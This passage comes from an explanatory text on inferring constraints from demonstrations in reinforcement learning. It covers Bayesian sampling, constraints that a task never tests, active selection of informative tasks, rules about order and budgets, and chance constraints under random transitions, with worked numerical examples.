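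Penalties have their own drawbacks. The size of a penalty reflects how often people break a rule, regardless of how much harm results. If one person in 100 steps in a puddle and one in 100 steps off a ledge, the two squares can get the same penalty of 4.6. A robot that plans with these penalties will step off the ledge whenever doing so saves more than 4.6 in reward. If nobody crosses a square, a larger penalty always fits slightly better, so the learned size depends on when training stops.

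### Sampling many sets of constraints

Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, still ask whether each state is constrained, but answer with a probability. Their method draws many sets of constraints at random, in proportion to each set's probability given the demonstrations, instead of returning one best set.

It does so with Markov chain Monte Carlo, the random sampling described earlier for expert preferences. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, each set is a list with a 1 for every constrained state and a 0 for every other state, and each proposal changes part of the list. With a uniform prior, the sampler accepts any change that makes the demonstrations more likely. If a change makes them half as likely, the sampler accepts it half the time. After many steps, the share of lists that mark a state as constrained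 estimates the probability that the state is constrained.

The method can tolerate violations if a constrained state carries a large penalty and stays physically reachable. In a simplified version that works with whole routes, suppose the penalty for crossing a constrained square is 10 and half of all nominal routes cross it. Each person who avoids the square raises the log-likelihood of the constraint by 0.69 relative to no constraint, and each person who crosses lowers it by 9.3, so fourteen people who avoid the square outweigh one who crosses. With 99 who avoid it and one who crosses, the likelihood ratio is about 6 × 10²⁵ to one in favour of the constraint, although the greedy algorithm would discard it.

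The approach extends Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007 to infer rewards. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the demonstrations can be incomplete or suboptimal, because the likelihood usually gives each action in each state its own probability, and better actions get higher ones. A few seconds of video from the middle of a walk therefore count as evidence. Papadimitriou and colleagues claim the same advantages for inferring constraints and say their method also handles random transitions.

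They report that it inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods and led to safer policies. For larger problems, they propose a version that infers constraints in separate parts of the environment and combines the results.

The probabilities also contain information that the greedy list omits. A square that demonstrators crossed gets a probability near 0, and a square they clearly avoided gets one near 1. A square in a far corner that no sensible route would use stays near its prior, perhaps 0.5. The greedy algorithm leaves both the crossed square and the corner square off its list, although the demonstrations provide evidence about only the crossed one.

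This extra information requires more computation, because each proposed change can need a new policy. *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a Berkeley dissertation, presents the preference-based method as a successor that avoids this step. The expert ranks groups of demonstrations that can differ in how badly they break the rules, so violations become useful evidence. For continuous states, *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes using variational inference to fit an approximate distribution over constraints directly, because a single estimate may be inaccurate.

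### Constraints that the task never tests

On Scobee and Sastry's grid, the real agents could not move diagonally up and left. The algorithm never inferred this constraint, even from 100 demonstrations with no violations. Such a move would have taken the agents away from their goal in the bottom-right corner, so the nominal model already gave it very little probability, and its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a constraint.

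This omission does little harm when the observer only wants to predict behavior on the same task. If the model is otherwise correct and the missing constraint has an eliminated mass of p, its predicted probabilities are off by at most p. For example, if p = 0.01 and the model predicts that 30% of agents pass through some square, the true figure is between 29% and 31%. The error from each missing constraint is negligible, but several can add up to a larger one.

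The same list could be dangerous in another task. Suppose a robot has to go from the bottom-right corner of the grid to the top-left corner, with no obstacles in the way. The shortest route is eight moves up and left, so a robot that relied on the list would break the constraint at every step. The bound on the error doesn't apply to the new task, because p depends on the task.

The number of demonstrations needed also depends on the task. If a constraint has a prior probability of 0.1 and its eliminated mass in a task is 0.01, the observer needs 512 demonstrations without a violation before the probability that the constraint is real reaches 95%. In a task where the mass is 0.5, eight are enough. After 100 such demonstrations of the first task, the probability is only 0.23, so a constraint that has not been inferred may still be real.

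In their follow-up, Glazier and colleagues chose not to report false negatives because counting undiscoverable constraints as errors would be misleading. For example, if no reasonable path goes near some blocked squares in the upper left of a grid, no method could discover them. But an algorithm that returned an empty list would never produce a false positive, so the false positive rate is not enough on its own. Glazier and colleagues also report the KL divergence, which rises when a missing constraint matters for the current task but can't reveal constraints that matter only for other tasks.

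They did test whether penalties learned in one task help in another. Their method first learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid. They then moved the start, the goal, the coloured squares and the constrained squares, and collected 50 demonstrations on the new grid. One version of the method started from the earlier penalties and another from nothing. Over 50 repetitions, the first version learned faster and ended with a higher average reward and a lower divergence. The useful penalties must have been those on actions and colours, since the constrained squares had moved.

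### Asking for informative demonstrations

An observer who can choose the task can pick a useful one instead of waiting for it. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this point about rewards, noting that a measure of uncertainty shows where demonstrations have given no information, and so where to collect more.

With little extra work, the greedy method can help an observer choose a task that tests a doubtful constraint. The mass p that the constraint eliminates doesn't depend on the demonstrations, so the observer can compute it in advance for different starts and goals and ask for a demonstration of a task where p is large. If p = 0.5, a demonstration that violates the supposed constraint rules it out, and one that doesn't doubles the odds that the constraint is real. The 9-by-9 grid has 6,480 pairs of different start and goal squares. The recursion of McPherson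 and colleagues gives a result for every start at once, so 81 sweeps, one for each goal, would cover all the pairs.

Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, developed a method of this kind for robots that move continuously. It represents the unknown constraint as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives both an estimate and a measure of uncertainty at every point. The function is positive where the robot may not go and zero on the boundary of that region. The method repeats the following steps:

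1. Find the points where the existing demonstrations press against the constraint, and fit the Gaussian process to them.
2. Draw several possible constraints from it.
3. On the boundary of each one, find the point where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.
4. Choose a start and a goal so that the shortest safe route between them should touch the boundary near that point.
5. Collect demonstrations for these starts and goals, add them to the data and begin again.

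The fourth step depends on the shape of the obstacle. If its boundary bulges outwards, the method searches for a start and a goal on opposite sides of the bulge, so the robot has to go round it. If the boundary curves inwards, this may not work, so the method also searches along the line straight through the boundary. The shape isn't known in advance, so the method requests both kinds of demonstration.

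In simulation, Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. They tested thousands of points and counted how many each version correctly classified as safe or unsafe.

| Robot and constraint | Chosen starts and goals | Random starts and goals |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first constraint | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, second constraint | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle, third constraint | 99.56% | 94.92% |
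| Quadcopter | 99.19% | 94.23% |

For the quadcopter, choosing the tasks cut the share of misclassified points from 5.8% to 0.8%. Most of the difference was near the edges of the obstacles, where errors in either direction matter to a robot trying to pass close by. Qiu and colleagues also report better results for a seven-joint arm, both in simulation and on a real arm, but give no accuracy figures for the arm.

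The method relies on demonstrations that are at least locally optimal, which an optimiser supplied in the simulations. A person who wandered slightly away from the obstacle would leave no point of contact to learn from. The method also has to request starts and goals without being certain they are safe, and in most searches Qiu and colleagues required only a 55% probability of safety. A human demonstrator could presumably refuse an unsafe request, and the refusal would be informative.

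### Rules that are missing from the list

Even perfect demonstrations of well-chosen tasks can't help if no candidate matches the real rule. Some ordinary rules can't be written as a ban on a single state, action or feature.

One example is a rule about the order of events. Suppose visitors arrive in a hall. One door leads to the laboratory and another to a side room with a desk, where they must first collect a badge. The nominal model predicts that 60% of visitors will go straight to the laboratory and 40% will visit the desk first. Every demonstrator visits the desk, returns to the hall and then enters the laboratory.

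The direct route goes from the hall into the laboratory, and every demonstrator made the same move after collecting a badge. Each state and action on the forbidden route therefore appears in a demonstration, so the compatibility condition rules them all out as constraints. The algorithm returns no constraints and keeps predicting that 60% of visitors will skip the desk, however many demonstrations it receives. Forbidding a larger set of state-action pairs wouldn't work either.

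The observer can fix this by putting the missing information into the state. If "in the hall with a badge" and "in the hall without a badge" are different states, then "in the laboratory without a badge" is also a state. It has an eliminated mass of 0.6, no demonstration uses it, and the algorithm selects it. But each added yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so ten would turn the grid's 81 squares into 82,944 states.

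For the rule "no laboratory before the desk", the forward pass already gives the eliminated mass. Suppose visitors stay in the laboratory once they arrive. With the desk as the candidate, the laboratory then has D = 1 and Φ = 0.4 at the horizon, because all visitors end up there but only 40% went to the desk first. The eliminated mass is the difference, 0.6.

A limit on a total causes a different problem. Glazier and colleagues define a general constrained MDP in which each step has a cost and a trajectory's total cost may not exceed a budget. A prohibition is the special case with a budget of zero. With any larger budget, an agent may sometimes take each costly step but can't take all of them in one trajectory.

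Suppose a delivery robot can take three shortcuts over rough ground, and under the nominal model it takes each one independently with probability 0.5. The real robot's battery allows at most one shortcut per trip. This leaves four of the eight equally likely combinations, so the true rule has an eliminated mass of 0.5. If the robot chooses among those four with equal probability, it uses each shortcut on a quarter of its trips.

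After three demonstrations, there is a 42% chance that the robot hasn't yet used the first shortcut, in which case the algorithm could forbid it, a false positive. The chance falls to 6% after ten demonstrations and 0.02% after 30. By then the robot has almost certainly used all three shortcuts, so the algorithm forbids nothing and still predicts that half of all trips will include two or more. More data therefore removes the false positive but doesn't reveal the true rule. Adding a counter to the state for the shortcuts used so far would let the algorithm express that rule as a set of forbidden states.

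An observer can look for signs that the list of constraints is incomplete. In both examples, the demonstrators keep taking longer routes than the final model predicts. If the model gives each trip a one-half probability of including at most one shortcut, the probability that 20 trips in a row all do so is about one in a million. Such a run shows that something is wrong with the model, but not whether a constraint is missing or the reward is wrong.

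### When actions have random results

Scobee and Sastry expect their trajectory formula to remain a reasonable approximation under random transitions if the randomness has little effect on the agent's behavior. When the effect is larger, using the formula can cause the method to miss a real constraint.

Suppose a traveller can take a safe road, with a reward of −3, or a rope bridge. The bridge is equally likely to hold, for a reward of 0, or break, for a reward of −10. The usual extension of the formula multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability of its random outcomes. This gives weights of 0.050 for the road, 0.500 for a successful crossing and 0.00002 for a failed one. The model therefore predicts that 91% of travellers will take the bridge, and that it will almost never break under them. The earlier example of the robot and the wind shows the same flaw.

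A traveller who can't foresee the outcome should judge the bridge by its average reward, which is −5. The maximum causal entropy model described earlier gives the bridge a probability of 12% and the road 88%.

Suppose the road is closed, so everyone takes the bridge. Under the trajectory formula, forbidding the road removes 9.1% of the probability, a KL drop of 0.095. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm doesn't select this constraint. Under the causal model, the drop is 2.13, well above the threshold.

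McPherson and colleagues rebuilt the method on the causal model. The backward pass becomes

Z_t(s) = Σ exp( r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) ln Z_{t+1}(s′) ),

where the outer sum runs over the allowed actions and the inner sum over the possible next states. The model averages the logarithms of the future values over what might happen, which in the example gives the bridge its −5.

Demonstrators can also violate a constraint by chance. On the grid that McPherson and colleagues used, each move has a 10% chance of slipping in one of the other seven directions, so the chance of slipping into any particular neighbouring square is about 1.4%. If 100 demonstrators each take one step beside a forbidden square, there is a 24% chance that none of them slips into it. In the other 76% of cases, a strict compatibility condition would discard a true constraint that nobody meant to break.

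They avoid this by replacing the prohibition with a *chance constraint*, the limit on risk mentioned earlier, written ψ. A demonstration then breaks the constraint only if the agent chose an action whose risk was above ψ, wherever it ended up. With ψ = 0.25, aiming at the forbidden square breaks the constraint because the move succeeds 90% of the time, but walking past the square doesn't, even if the agent slips in. On this grid, any limit between 1.4% and 90% would have the same effect.

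A limit of zero would be impossible to obey, since every move from a neighbouring square has some chance of ending in the forbidden one. McPherson and colleagues therefore set the limit high enough to leave every neighbouring state at least one allowed action.

In their test with 100 simulated demonstrations, they fixed ψ at 0.25 for both the real constraints and the candidates. They say that the algorithm had recovered the true constraints by its fifth step. But when it made the boundary error described earlier, at the sixth step, it was still missing true constraints outside the demonstrated area, so the recovery must have been complete only for the constraints that the task tested. The causal model corrects the predictions for random outcomes, but it can't supply evidence about places the demonstrators had no reason to visit.

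The experiment also gave the algorithm the correct risk limit. When the observer must learn the limit from the riskiest move in the demonstrations, one careless choice can still remove the constraint. If a single demonstrator on this grid aims at the forbidden square, the learned limit rises to 0.9, which no move exceeds.

McPherson and colleagues acknowledge that people also misjudge risks, and suggest that models from psychology, which allow for distorted probabilities, might describe human experts better. If a demonstrator accepts a 30% risk because they think it is 10%, the observer will learn a limit of 30% from someone who meant to accept no more than 10%.
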